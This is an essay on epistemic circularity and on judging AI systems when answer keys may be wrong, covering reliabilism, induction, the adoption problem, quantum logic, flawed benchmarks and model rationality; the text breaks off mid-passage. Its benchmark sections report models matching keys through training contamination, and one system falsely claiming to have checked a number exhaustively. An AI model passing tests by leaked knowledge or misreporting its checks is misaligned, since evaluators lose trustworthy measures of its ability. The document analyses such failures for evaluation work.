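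Vogel meant this as an objection to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. On this theory, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full because the gauge is reliable. The rest of her reasoning looks ordinary, yet she has not tested the gauge.

### A test that cannot fail

Let R be the claim that the gauge is reliable and E the ten matches in Roxanne's notebook. The *likelihood ratio*, P(E given R) / P(E given not-R), is the number by which E multiplies the odds on R. Roxanne would have written down ten matches even if the gauge were broken, so both probabilities are 1. The ratio is therefore also 1, and the matches don't change the odds on R.

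A dipstick could have disagreed with the gauge. Suppose the gauge has five marks, and a broken gauge points to one of them at random. A reliable gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time and a broken one 20%. If Roxanne starts with even odds that the gauge is reliable, one agreement multiplies those odds by 4.75 and raises the probability to 0.83. One disagreement instead multiplies them by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, and lowers the probability to 0.06.

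Titelbaum's diagnosis is that an investigation that cannot undermine a conclusion cannot support it either. The laws of probability imply something similar, because

P(R) = P(E) × P(R given E) + P(not-E) × P(R given not-E).

Roxanne's present probability is a weighted average of the probabilities she might end up with, so if no result could lower it, none can raise it. Titelbaum also imagines a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing made-up ones if he doesn't. Even if every story is true, the king learns nothing about the jester by listening.

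If the gauge still read "full" after 300 miles without a stop for fuel, Roxanne would have a reason to distrust it. Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive the car or add some fuel each day, so that she can't expect any pattern in the readings. Regnault used a check of this kind when he compared thermometers of the same type with each other. The comparison needed no outside standard, but it could still show that the thermometers were unreliable.

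If someone had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge, it would not help Roxanne check the gauge. She also relies on her eyesight in this check, because she has to read the dipstick.

### Checking the senses with the senses

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable. Suppose you look out of the window and believe there is a goldfinch outside. I can check by looking too, or by examining a photograph, but then I rely on my own eyes. Even if ecology became exact enough to calculate where the goldfinch must be, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position, the theory and the data would still come from observation. Successful predictions don't help either, since somebody has to look to see whether they came true.

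Alston imagined someone who lists many beliefs that people formed by looking, reports that 97% of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. This argument isn't *logically circular*, because its conclusion isn't one of its premises. But anyone who accepts the reports is already trusting perception in practice, which Alston called *epistemic circularity*.

Alston argued that an argument for the reliability of perception can justify its conclusion even if it relies on perception, provided that seeing a tree is enough to justify believing the tree is there when one has no reason for doubt. If we first had to justify our trust in sight, we would also have to justify whatever we used to do that, and so on. Alston conceded that the argument could not convince anybody who really doubted perception. He also thought that nobody could justify every belief used in justifying another,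 because the attempt would soon need the reliability of perception as a premise. He thought this hurt philosophers' pride but did not threaten ordinary knowledge.

Fortune tellers can use the same defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes Alston's later remark that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, we can use its track record to show that it is. This doesn't help anyone who wants to know which sources to trust. Richard Fumerton concluded that theories which permit such arguments must be false. But if we had to know a source was reliable before learning anything from it, we might never learn anything, because we find out whether a source is reliable by learning that some of what it tells us is true. In *Proper bootstrapping*, Douven and Kelp (2013) argue that fairly modest restrictions would block the objection to reliabilism without banning all reasoning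 like Roxanne's.

Perception is easier to check than Roxanne's gauge because a second look can disagree with the first. Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision were unreliable at random, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. The fact that our senses mostly agree is therefore some evidence that they are not unreliable in this way. This check would miss a systematic distortion, just as relabelled air thermometers would still agree with one another.

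### Induction and counter-induction

We can check some rules of reasoning without relying on them, as when we test the gambler's rule against records of coin tosses. But to use the records as a guide to future tosses, we need *induction*, the practice of expecting what has happened so far to continue. Induction has worked well up to now. As Hume pointed out, that is a reason to rely on it tomorrow only if past success is a guide to the future, which is what induction assumes.

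One hypothesis is that the Sun rises every day. Another is that it rises every day through today and then stops. Both give every past sunrise a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. The record of past sunrises is strong evidence against many other hypotheses, such as that the Sun rises on half of all days at random. But anyone who now thinks the first hypothesis is more probable than the second must have thought so before looking at the record.

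Yudkowsky's essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) shows how much depends on such starting assumptions. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If she started out assuming that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, and that the proportion stays fixed, the chance that the next ball is red is 4/11. If she instead knew that the urn began with ten of each colour, the same draws leave seven red balls among the remaining eleven, so the chance is 7/11.

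The first answer comes from Laplace's rule. After R red balls and W white ones, the probability of red is

(R + 1) / (R + W + 2).

A *counter-inductor* uses W + 1 as the numerator instead, so the more often something has happened, the less he expects it to happen again. After 1,000 sunrises in a row, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 1,001/1,002, and the counter-inductor gives it 1/1,002.

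A counter-inductor expects past patterns to fail, like a gambler who thinks a losing streak makes a win more likely. He can defend his rule by applying it to its own failures, since a rule that has always failed should, by his reasoning, work next time. Yudkowsky imagines such beings saying, "Because it's never worked for us before!" An inductor argues that induction has usually worked and so will work next time. Both rules pass when each is used to judge its own record.

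### What self-support excludes

Several philosophers, including James Van Cleve in 1984, have defended inductive arguments for induction. They call such an argument *rule-circular* because it uses a rule to support that same rule without making the rule's reliability a premise. Their defence resembles Alston's. If induction is reliable, they argue, someone can gain justification by using it without first showing that it is reliable.

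Susan Haack showed in 1976 that a plainly invalid rule can have a rule-circular defence too. One such rule lets us infer A from "if A, then B" and B. Since rain wets the street, the rule would let us conclude from a wet street that it has rained, even if someone has just washed the street. A defender of the rule might start by supposing that "if A, then B" is true and B is true. If A is true, then B is true. B is true, so A is true. The last step uses the rule being defended.

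Defenders of rule-circular arguments therefore have to say which rules people may use without a prior justification. In 2000 Paul Boghossian suggested that these are the rules someone must follow to have certain concepts. Someone who never infers B from A and "if A, then B" arguably doesn't understand "if", which is a reason to treat this rule differently from Haack's. It is less clear that understanding any word requires induction, so the suggestion doesn't help much against the counter-inductor.

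Yudkowsky accepts that we can examine our present standards only by using them, but he distinguishes this from exempting an assumption from examination. When he asks whether he should trust his brain, he looks at where it goes wrong and how natural selection produced it, and is prepared to change any principle that fails by his own standards. He contrasts this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sheet supports itself, but we have no plausible account of how the writer could have found out the mass of helium by writing it, whereas we can explain why reasoners who expected the opposite of what usually happens would have died out.

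That account rests on evidence from biology, from which the counter-inductor will draw the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky says that you can't explain any argument to a rock, and that he doesn't expect anybody to justify induction from nothing. His advice is good for someone who already reasons inductively, but it doesn't give an independent reason to start.

Still, some rules fail their own test. For example, no experiment has established the rule "Accept only what an experiment has established." In 1971 David Lewis compared such rules to a consumer magazine that rates consumer magazines. If the magazine recommends a rival and rates itself unacceptable, we can't go on trusting it completely. Induction could have failed its own test too. If its predictions had mostly been wrong, we would have had inductive grounds to expect more failures. Counter-induction, which predicts that past patterns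 will reverse, would fail its own test if it began to succeed, because by its own rule those successes would be a reason to expect failure.

Many rules pass, however. Under squared error, which rewards honesty, a woman who thinks rain is 60% likely and a man who thinks it is 1% likely each expect their own forecast to score best, even though at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather.

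### The Tortoise and the raven

Lewis Carroll raised a related difficulty for logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles offers the Tortoise two premises and a conclusion:

(A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.

(B) The two sides of this triangle are things that are equal to the same.

(Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and asks Achilles to treat him as someone who doesn't yet accept that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks him to grant this and writes it down as C. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, because he has not yet granted that if A, B *and* C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as D, and the list never ends. The usual moral is that a rule of inference is something people do with premises, so they still have to draw the conclusion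 after adding the rule to the premises. Similarly, if the carrying pin in Husserl's calculating machine has snapped, engraving the rule for carrying on the lid won't make the machine carry.

Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, describe what Saul Kripke took from the story. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) quote his example, which Romina Padró reported in her account of his work. Kripke imagines a man who believes that all ravens are black, but can't infer that a particular raven is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and the man believes him. But this is also a universal statement. To apply it to "all ravens are black", the man would have to infer an instance from it, which he can't do, so his new belief doesn't help him make the inference.

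Padró called this the *adoption problem*. Peter Susanszky, in the Saul Kripke Center's *Young Scholars Series* (2021), defines adopting a rule as coming to infer in accordance with it because one accepts it as correct. Many rules can be adopted this way. A student who already reasons well can read that "not both A and B" and "A" together imply "not B", and begin to use this rule. But to apply what she has read, she must already be able to move from a general statement to a particular case, and from "if these are true, so is that" and "these are true" to "that". She can't acquire those two abilities by reading statements of them, because she would need both to apply what she read.

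Kripke used the adoption problem to argue that logic cannot, in an important sense, be revised. He was arguing against Quine, who held that experience could lead us to revise any statement, including a law of logic. Fiore (2022), in *What the Adoption Problem Does Not Show*, disputes the inference from claims about adopting logic to claims about revising it. Cohnitz and Nicolai argue that Quine can accept that basic reasoning skills are impossible to adopt. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, think the problem rests on natural but resistible assumptions.

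These critics have a good case, because evidence that a rule is valid is different from the ability to use it. Kripke's expertise might give the man in his example excellent evidence that the rule about universal statements is valid. Perhaps the man could learn to use it through practice, as people learn to swim. The adoption problem also concerns starting to use a rule, so it doesn't show that someone can't stop using one.

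### Could physics change logic?

In 1968 Hilary Putnam argued that quantum mechanics gave physicists reason to abandon the *distributive law* of logic, which says that "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". For example, if Pip is a bird and is either male or female, then Pip is a male bird or a female bird. Putnam compared the change to physicists giving up Euclid's geometry when they adopted general relativity.

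Putnam's *How to Think Quantum-Logically* gives the example of a particle called Oscar. In quantum logic, we can say that Oscar has some position and that it has some momentum, but we cannot conclude that there is a particular position and a particular momentum that Oscar has together.

The spin of an electron is simpler, because a measurement of it has only two possible results. Measured vertically, the spin is up or down, and measured horizontally, it is left or right. No state of the electron makes both results certain in advance. Physicists represent each result by a line through a point. In quantum logic, "and" stands for whatever two lines have in common, and "or" stands for the smallest flat space that contains both of them. If U, L and R are the lines for up, left and right, then

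U and (L or R) = U and (the whole plane) = U,

(U and L) or (U and R) = (the point) or (the point) = the point.

The point represents an impossibility. So for an electron whose spin is up, the left-hand expression in the first line is true and the one in the second is false, although the two are equivalent under the distributive law.

One response is that "or" has changed its meaning. In ordinary speech, "left or right" is true only if one of the two is true. For an electron whose spin is up, a classical logician can say that neither is true until somebody measures it. Then U is true, "L or R" is false, and the distributive law survives. Gardner similarly objected in *Is Quantum Logic Really Logic?* that the new connectives depend on an empirical ordering of propositions and not on whether their parts are true. He also argued that physicists can resolve the paradoxes of quantum theory without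 changing logic.

Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, attributes three claims to Putnam: that quantum mechanics gives an empirical motive for a new logic, that the new logic is the true one, and that adopting it would remove all the paradoxes. Most of the debate was about the last claim and ended with its rejection. This removed much of the benefit that was supposed to justify changing logic, but it didn't prove that no future physics could justify a change. Drozdowska, in *Quantum logic and the question of the empiricality of logic*, similarly accepts much of the criticism by Michael Dummett and Kripke but denies that it refutes the idea that logic could be empirical.

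Critics also accused Putnam of using classical logic to argue for quantum logic. *Quantum Logic and Logical Schizophrenia*, the abstract of a talk, defends him on the grounds that the two logics agree in familiar cases. When we consider only up and down, whose lines are at right angles, the distributive law holds for every combination. A quantum logician can likewise reason classically about laboratory notes and the merits of theories, provided the distributive law holds there too.

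### Which logic does the comparing?

Many recent philosophers agree with Putnam that we should choose a logic as we choose a scientific theory, though they don't expect physics to provide most of the evidence. This view is called *anti-exceptionalism* about logic, a term that *Making Exceptions* (Wright 2021) traces to Timothy Williamson. *Anti-Exceptionalism about Logic Part I* (Martin 2024) describes it as the view that we justify logics by methods of theory choice like those of the sciences, using evidence that depends at least partly on experience. Williamson would compare rival logics by how well they fit the evidence, how simple they are and how much they allow us to derive.

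The liar paradox is a standard test case. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, then things are as it says, so L is not true. If L is not true, then things are as it says, so L is true. In classical logic, every statement or its denial holds (the law of *excluded middle*), so L is either true or not true, and both lead to a contradiction. One can keep classical logic and restrict the principle that a sentence is true exactly when things are as it says, or keep that principle and give up excluded middle, at least for sentences like L.

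Williamson prefers classical logic, partly because of its strength and its record in mathematics. Ole Hjortland, who agrees with him that logical theories should be assessed much as scientific theories are, replied in 2017 that the mathematical record doesn't favour classical logic so clearly, because a rival logician can accept excluded middle as a special assumption about mathematics and give it up for sentences about truth. Logicians who agree on every proof can therefore still disagree about whether it is worse to restrict a principle of truth or a law of logic.

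They also need some logic to find out what the drawbacks are. Any of the rival logics will do for much of this work. Anyone can check line by line whether a proof follows the rules of classical logic, as a chess referee checks that each move was legal. Someone who doubts the law of excluded middle can do this as well as a classical logician, since both can match a general rule to a particular line.

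The shared part is not enough when the rivals disagree about a rule that the comparison uses. Graham Priest holds that the liar sentence is both true and false, and his logic prevents this contradiction from implying everything else. Most logicians would reject a theory of truth if it implied a contradiction. Priest does not think that every contradiction is a reason for rejection, so rejecting his theory on that ground assumes something he denies.

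If a logician compares logics using her own and a rival comes out ahead, she has a reason to change her mind that doesn't depend on accepting the rival first. If each logic ranks itself first, their defenders are in much the same position as the inductor and the counter-inductor, except that they usually share many more rules. They can look for a case in which those shared rules are enough to show that one theory implies something neither side will accept.

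## When an AI system and the answer key disagree

Logicians who disagree about excluded middle can still check together whether a proof follows a given set of rules. Engineers who test AI systems need similar common ground when a system's answer differs from the stored one. They usually test reasoning with a *benchmark*, a fixed set of problems with an *answer key*, which may be a list of answers or a suite of tests to run on the system's output. The system's score is its pass rate, the share of problems on which its output agrees with the key, so a disagreement lowers the score even if the key is wrong.

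### What a score measures

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, describes the scoring in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). An AI system can reason at length and run calculations, and then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. It gets one point for a correct answer and none otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

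Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems and ten of them have wrong keys. A system that is always right scores at most 90. A system that scores 95 must have given at least five wrong answers that match the key. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or it may have seen the key during training, which engineers call *contamination*.

Wrong keys also account for a larger share of the failures as systems improve. If a system solves a fraction *a* of the 90 sound problems and never matches a wrong key, it fails 90(1 − *a*) + 10 problems, ten of them because the key is wrong. Those ten make up 18% of the failures when *a* is 0.5, 53% when it is 0.9, and 92% when it is 0.99.

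Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often a label is wrong when every image classifier fails, using 50,000 labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection. People had already relabelled the photographs, and by one relabelling 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 photographs that all 66 of Guo's classifiers got wrong, the figure was 61%. Unanimous failure therefore multiplied the odds of a wrong label by more than 12, from about 1:8 to 1.6:1. A second relabelling gave 69% instead of 61%, and the two agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the photographs. People often make a harder benchmark by keeping only the examples that current systems fail, so they collect wrong labels too. In ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built this way, 32% of the photographs from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

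### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each comes from a request that the developers of an open-source project had already resolved. The system receives the request and the old code but not the tests. Its solution passes if it satisfies the tests for the requested change and doesn't break anything that worked before. Three experts had reviewed every problem to remove unfair ones.

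OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked the faults they found. They concluded that at least 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of the solution that the request left open. For example, one user wanted a tool called pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in a program about what kind of data it uses. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the user had never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the request.

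The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer who worked only from the requests might not score much above 84%. The best system had reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the request did not specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from a later version of the software. Matching the answer key on these problems was a reason to trust the model's score less.

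Wrong answer keys can help expose contamination. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) points out that a system that has memorised the wrong answers should lose points when someone corrects them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that one model agreed with 78% of the labels the researchers had flagged as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. The researchers thought the model had seen the benchmark or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

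OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Software agents and a researcher then examined these and judged 200 broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers formed an opinion from the request, the tests and the original developers' solution before seeing the automated analysis. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post by someone who independently audited the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. This figure is lower, but some broken tasks can still be solved.

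The best pass rate on the public tasks was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the best system must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers thought about 69 tasks (9.4%) were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient and could pass an incomplete solution. Even if the system passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Broken tasks can therefore make a system look better than it is, as well as worse.

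### Wrong answers in mathematics and physics

FrontierMath's errors were much more common than its early checks suggested. Epoch AI had reviewers recheck a random sample of problems, and they found errors in about 1 in 20. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch planned a thorough human review. The June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, for a total of 42%. If errors were equally common in the early sample, the reviewers who rechecked it caught only about one in eight.

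Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". One slip in a long derivation is enough to make the stored number wrong. After the corrections, every system's score went up, but the ranking stayed much the same.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists to find out why leading systems scored badly on six physics benchmarks. They examined 308 answers that had been marked wrong. They blamed the problem or its stored solution for 194 of them, the grading for 95 and the AI system for only 19. One problem asked how tightly a rope pulls on three balls of weight P. The system answered P/(3√6) and the stored answer was √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and gave no credit. Another problem asked for an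 energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, though they give answers that differ by a factor of four.

### A puzzle with no solution

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning systems collapsed when puzzles became large enough. In one of the puzzles, described in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. The boat can't cross empty, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless his own agent is there too. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the larger puzzles had no solution, so the researchers had marked the systems wrong for not solving them. Lawsen credited the AI system Claude Opus with much of the reply, but had noticed this mistake himself.

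The impossible cases have six or more actor-agent pairs and a boat that holds three. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with his own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. With six pairs, the first crossing that carries any agents can take at most three, which leaves at least three pairs behind. If all the agents come back with the boat, they have gained nothing. Otherwise one pair comes back, since the boat has no room for two, and the near bank then has at least four pairs. The next crossing can take one pair, leaving at least three again, but it can't take four agents at once, so there are always agents on the near bank. With five pairs, the first crossing can leave as few as two pairs behind, a returning pair makes three, and the remaining three agents can cross together.

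This follows from the rules of the puzzle, so we can accept it without trusting Lawsen or any AI system. A computer can also check it by trying all 8,192 ways of placing twelve people and a boat on two banks. But the mistake doesn't explain everything the Apple team found. They also reported failures with three pairs and a boat for two, a puzzle that people can solve in eleven crossings.

### What shows that a key is wrong

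In each of these cases, reviewers judged the key by a more basic norm that its makers also accepted. For code, the norm was whether a program did what the user had requested. For mathematics and physics, it was whether the answer followed from the problem, and for the river crossing it was the puzzle's own rules. An answer key is somebody's attempt to record what such a norm requires, so it can be faulty in the way a thermometer can. (Whether the problems are worth setting in the first place is a matter of validation.)

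A system's disagreement with the key is a reason to check the key, but it doesn't show that the key is wrong. Even when many systems agree on a different answer, the key may be right. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve AI systems on medical questions. On 94 questions, every system's answer differed from the key and at least eight systems chose the same answer. An audit found fault with the key or the question in 59 of these and upheld the key in the other 35. The auditor and a second reviewer were also AI systems, and the researchers have released the doubtful questions for clinicians to check.

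The check also has to be independent of the key. A dipstick marked by copying a fuel gauge can't show that the gauge is wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors in benchmarks that ask systems to apply a written policy, such as an airline's baggage rules. Some errors affected both the process that generated the reference answers and the process that replayed them, so the replay could not reveal those errors.

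Reviewers make mistakes too, as the history of FrontierMath shows. AI reviewers can accept claims too readily. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), one system claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The AI auditor accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. People can also introduce new errors while fixing old ones. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) fixed one bug in its scoring program and accidentally created another that always listed the correct answers first. A system with a slight bias toward the first option then got a perfect score.

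### Correcting only some of the keys

Checking every problem takes a lot of work, so auditors often check only those where a leading system disagrees with the key. This can favour that system. For example, a test might have 100 true-or-false questions, ten of them with wrong keys. Systems A and B each correctly answer 72 of the 90 questions with sound keys and eight of the ten with wrong keys, for a total of 80. Their mistakes on the other two match the wrong keys, so both score 74 against the key.

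Now an auditor reviews only the questions on which A disagrees with the key. She corrects eight keys, and A gains eight points. She never sees the other two wrong keys, because A's wrong answers agree with them. Suppose B's two mistakes were on questions whose keys she corrected. B gains six points for its correct answers to the other six but loses two for its mistakes. It also gets no credit for its correct answers to the two questions she did not review.

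| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Original key | 74 | 74 |
| Key corrected only where A disagrees | 82 | 78 |
| Fully corrected key | 80 | 80 |

Every correction she made was right, but A now appears to be four points better than an equally good system. Both scores are closer to 80 than before, so the corrections help us estimate how good the systems are, but they mislead us about which one is better.

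Medical researchers face the same choice when a new test for an infection disagrees with an older, imperfect one. They can run a further test on only the patients whose results disagree, but the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against this because it gives biased estimates of the new test's accuracy. Using the older test as the standard without correction also gives biased estimates, and Green, Black and Johnson compared the two biases for chlamydia tests.

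Ansari and colleagues ran a similar risk. On four of their six benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that one system, GPT-5.6-Sol, had failed in every attempt. On one of these, the physics part of a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam, they removed 86 of the 202 questions, and the system's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The system got credit for about 95 questions before the removal and 91 after, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. A rival, Fable 5, started almost level at 47.0% and finished three points behind at 75.7%. This gap could easily be due to chance, but selective review would tend to favor GPT-5.6-Sol. Ansari and colleagues point out that GPT-5.6-Sol had often solved the removed questions correctly even though the stored solution was wrong. Their results on a 50-question benchmark of condensed-matter physics are more convincing, because they repaired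 29 questions and removed only one, and the score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

A better audit includes some questions on which nobody suspects the key. The medical audit covered 445 questions on which the four leading systems disagreed, 107 that all twelve systems missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve got right. The researchers shuffled these together, and the auditor chose its own answer before judging the key, without seeing any other system's answer. A second reviewer was then instructed to defend the key. Of the 136 faults the auditor reported, 125 survived this review, at most six of them in the random group of 60. Removing all 125 questions raised every system's score by two or three points and changed the ranking only by separating two tied systems.

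### What a proof checker checks

Benchmarks with numerical answers don't test whether a system can write a proof, and proofs are hard to grade. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* quotes mathematicians who evaluated proofs by AI systems. They found that a system may overstate a known theorem when citing it, or make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

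A proof checker such as Lean avoids this difficulty. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, and the AI system supplies a proof. Lean mechanically checks that every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark that works this way. It consists of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, so nobody could have written an answer key. Systems get credit for a proof or a disproof that passes the checker.

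Lean can check that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. For example, (n − 5) + 5 = n is true for every whole number n in ordinary arithmetic. It is false if someone writes it in Lean about natural numbers, because Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. When n is 3, the left-hand side is 0 + 5, which is 5. Lean would accept a disproof, and the disproof would be correct, even though the statement the writer had in mind is true.

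In November 2025 an AI system called Aristotle, built by the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof of an Erdős problem that turned out to be easier than the one mathematicians cared about. The problem starts with some whole numbers, or bases, such as 3, 4 and 7. If we subtract 1 from each and add up the reciprocals, the total must be at least 1. Here it is exactly 1, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Is every sufficiently large number a sum of distinct powers of these bases? The formal statement counted 1 as a power of each base, because any number to the power zero is 1. With the 1s included, there is a short proof. If x is any power after the 1s, then the powers of a base d that are smaller than x add up to at least

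(x − 1)/(d − 1).

Adding these totals for all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the reciprocals add up to at least 1. Each new power is therefore at most one more than the sum of all the smaller ones, so every whole number can be made by adding some of these powers. A 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues had posed a harder version without the 1s, and this argument doesn't apply to it. Lean was not at fault, and the translation was not entirely at fault, since Erdős seems to have stated the problem more loosely elsewhere.

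Epoch warns that the formal statements in its benchmark may contain errors. These are easier to look for than errors in a proof, because a statement may take a few lines and its proof hundreds of pages. But the person checking the statement has to know what problem it was meant to express. A surprisingly short proof is a good reason to reread the statement.

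## Judging AI reasoning where the norm is disputed

Reviewers who found errors in FrontierMath could correct them because everyone agreed that an answer should follow from the problem. People judging an AI system sometimes share no such norm. Psychologists who study human reasoning use the term *arbitration problem* for the problem of choosing between rival norms that lead to different judgments of the same performance. Correcting an answer key doesn't solve it, because each side would write a different key. People also disagree about whether any norm of reasoning applies to AI systems at all.

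### Arational or irrational

Someone who believes both that Paris is in France and that it isn't breaks a norm of rationality. A toaster can't break that norm, because it has no beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, call the person irrational and the toaster *arational*, and ask which a language model could be. A language model is an AI system that assigns a probability to each possible next token (roughly, the next word) of a text.

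Hofweber and colleagues start with belief. They grant that a language model's internal states represent the world, which tracks in the snow don't do on their own, even though we can learn about wildlife from them. But not every representation is a belief. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, but not for what we imagine. A woman who imagines that she is the head chef of a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't, but she would be mistaken if she believed it.

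Developers first train a model to predict how the texts in a huge collection continue. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the model's internal states at this stage aren't beliefs, because they are correct if they help with the prediction, even if they represent the world falsely. There is also no reason to require these states to be coherent, because the texts contradict each other. Human beliefs, by contrast, ought to be coherent because people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions.

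Most developers then have people rate the model's answers and train it further to give answers that get high ratings. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Those states can then be beliefs, to which norms of coherence apply.

This argument derives a function from a history of selection, as Millikan's account of the heart does, and it faces the same difficulty that Dretske's bacteria illustrate. Raters reward answers they *believe* are true, so where the raters were right, their ratings fit "be truthful" and "agree with the raters" equally well. If the function is to agree with the raters, a model that repeats their mistakes is working properly, and it need not be coherent where they contradict each other. Hofweber and colleagues mention the objection but leave it for later work.

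To apply the laws of probability to a model, they also need a measure of how strongly it believes something. They take the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities the model gives to every form of assent, such as "yes" or "sure", to get as(p). They do the same for dissent to get ds(p). The model's *credence* in p is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

which ignores evasive replies. Suppose assent to p has a probability of 0.60 and dissent 0.20, so the credence is 0.75. For not-p the figures are 0.36 and 0.44, so the credence is 0.45. The two credences add up to 1.20, which is incoherent. As in Carol's case, a coherent pair would be more accurate: credences of 0.65 and 0.35 lower the total squared error by 0.02 whether p is true or false. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained for truthfulness ought to have coherent credences, for the same reason that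 people ought to. They add that their measure wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

Incoherent credences still wouldn't show that the model was irrational. It learned from contradictory texts before anyone trained it to be truthful, so it may have failed at truthfulness or succeeded at capturing its texts. To separate the two, some of the same researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text and controlled the amount of incoherence in it. The model's probabilities tracked that amount. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective in the model, but we would expect the same result from a model that had only learned its data.

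Users have a reason to care about coherence even if models are arational. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) describe a consistency test called ACCoRD in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. In one kind of question, they ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of "A and B". The second probability should not be higher than the first. The test needs no answer key, just as Regnault needed no true temperature to see that his mercury thermometers disagreed. If the copies give inconsistent answers, we shouldn't rely on the model for those questions. In August 2026, even the best models were well short of full consistency.

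### Posting the letter or burning it

People who agree that a rule of logic applies may still disagree about which one. In standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation and permission, "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because "A" implies "A or B". Few people would accept this inference. Most people would infer from "You may eat an apple or a banana" that they may eat an apple, but that inference is not valid in the standard logic.

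Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, included both inferences in a test of language models, to find out whether the models follow the logic or ordinary judgement. They didn't have to decide which is right to find that out, but they would have to before marking an answer as a mistake. Other questions in the test avoid the dispute, because logicians and ordinary speakers agree that whatever is obligatory is permitted, and that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. These two statements are equivalent, so accepting only one of them is a mistake by either norm, yet even the best models often did so.

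### One box or two

The best-known dispute about how to choose concerns Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes it, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds a million dollars or nothing. A woman may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

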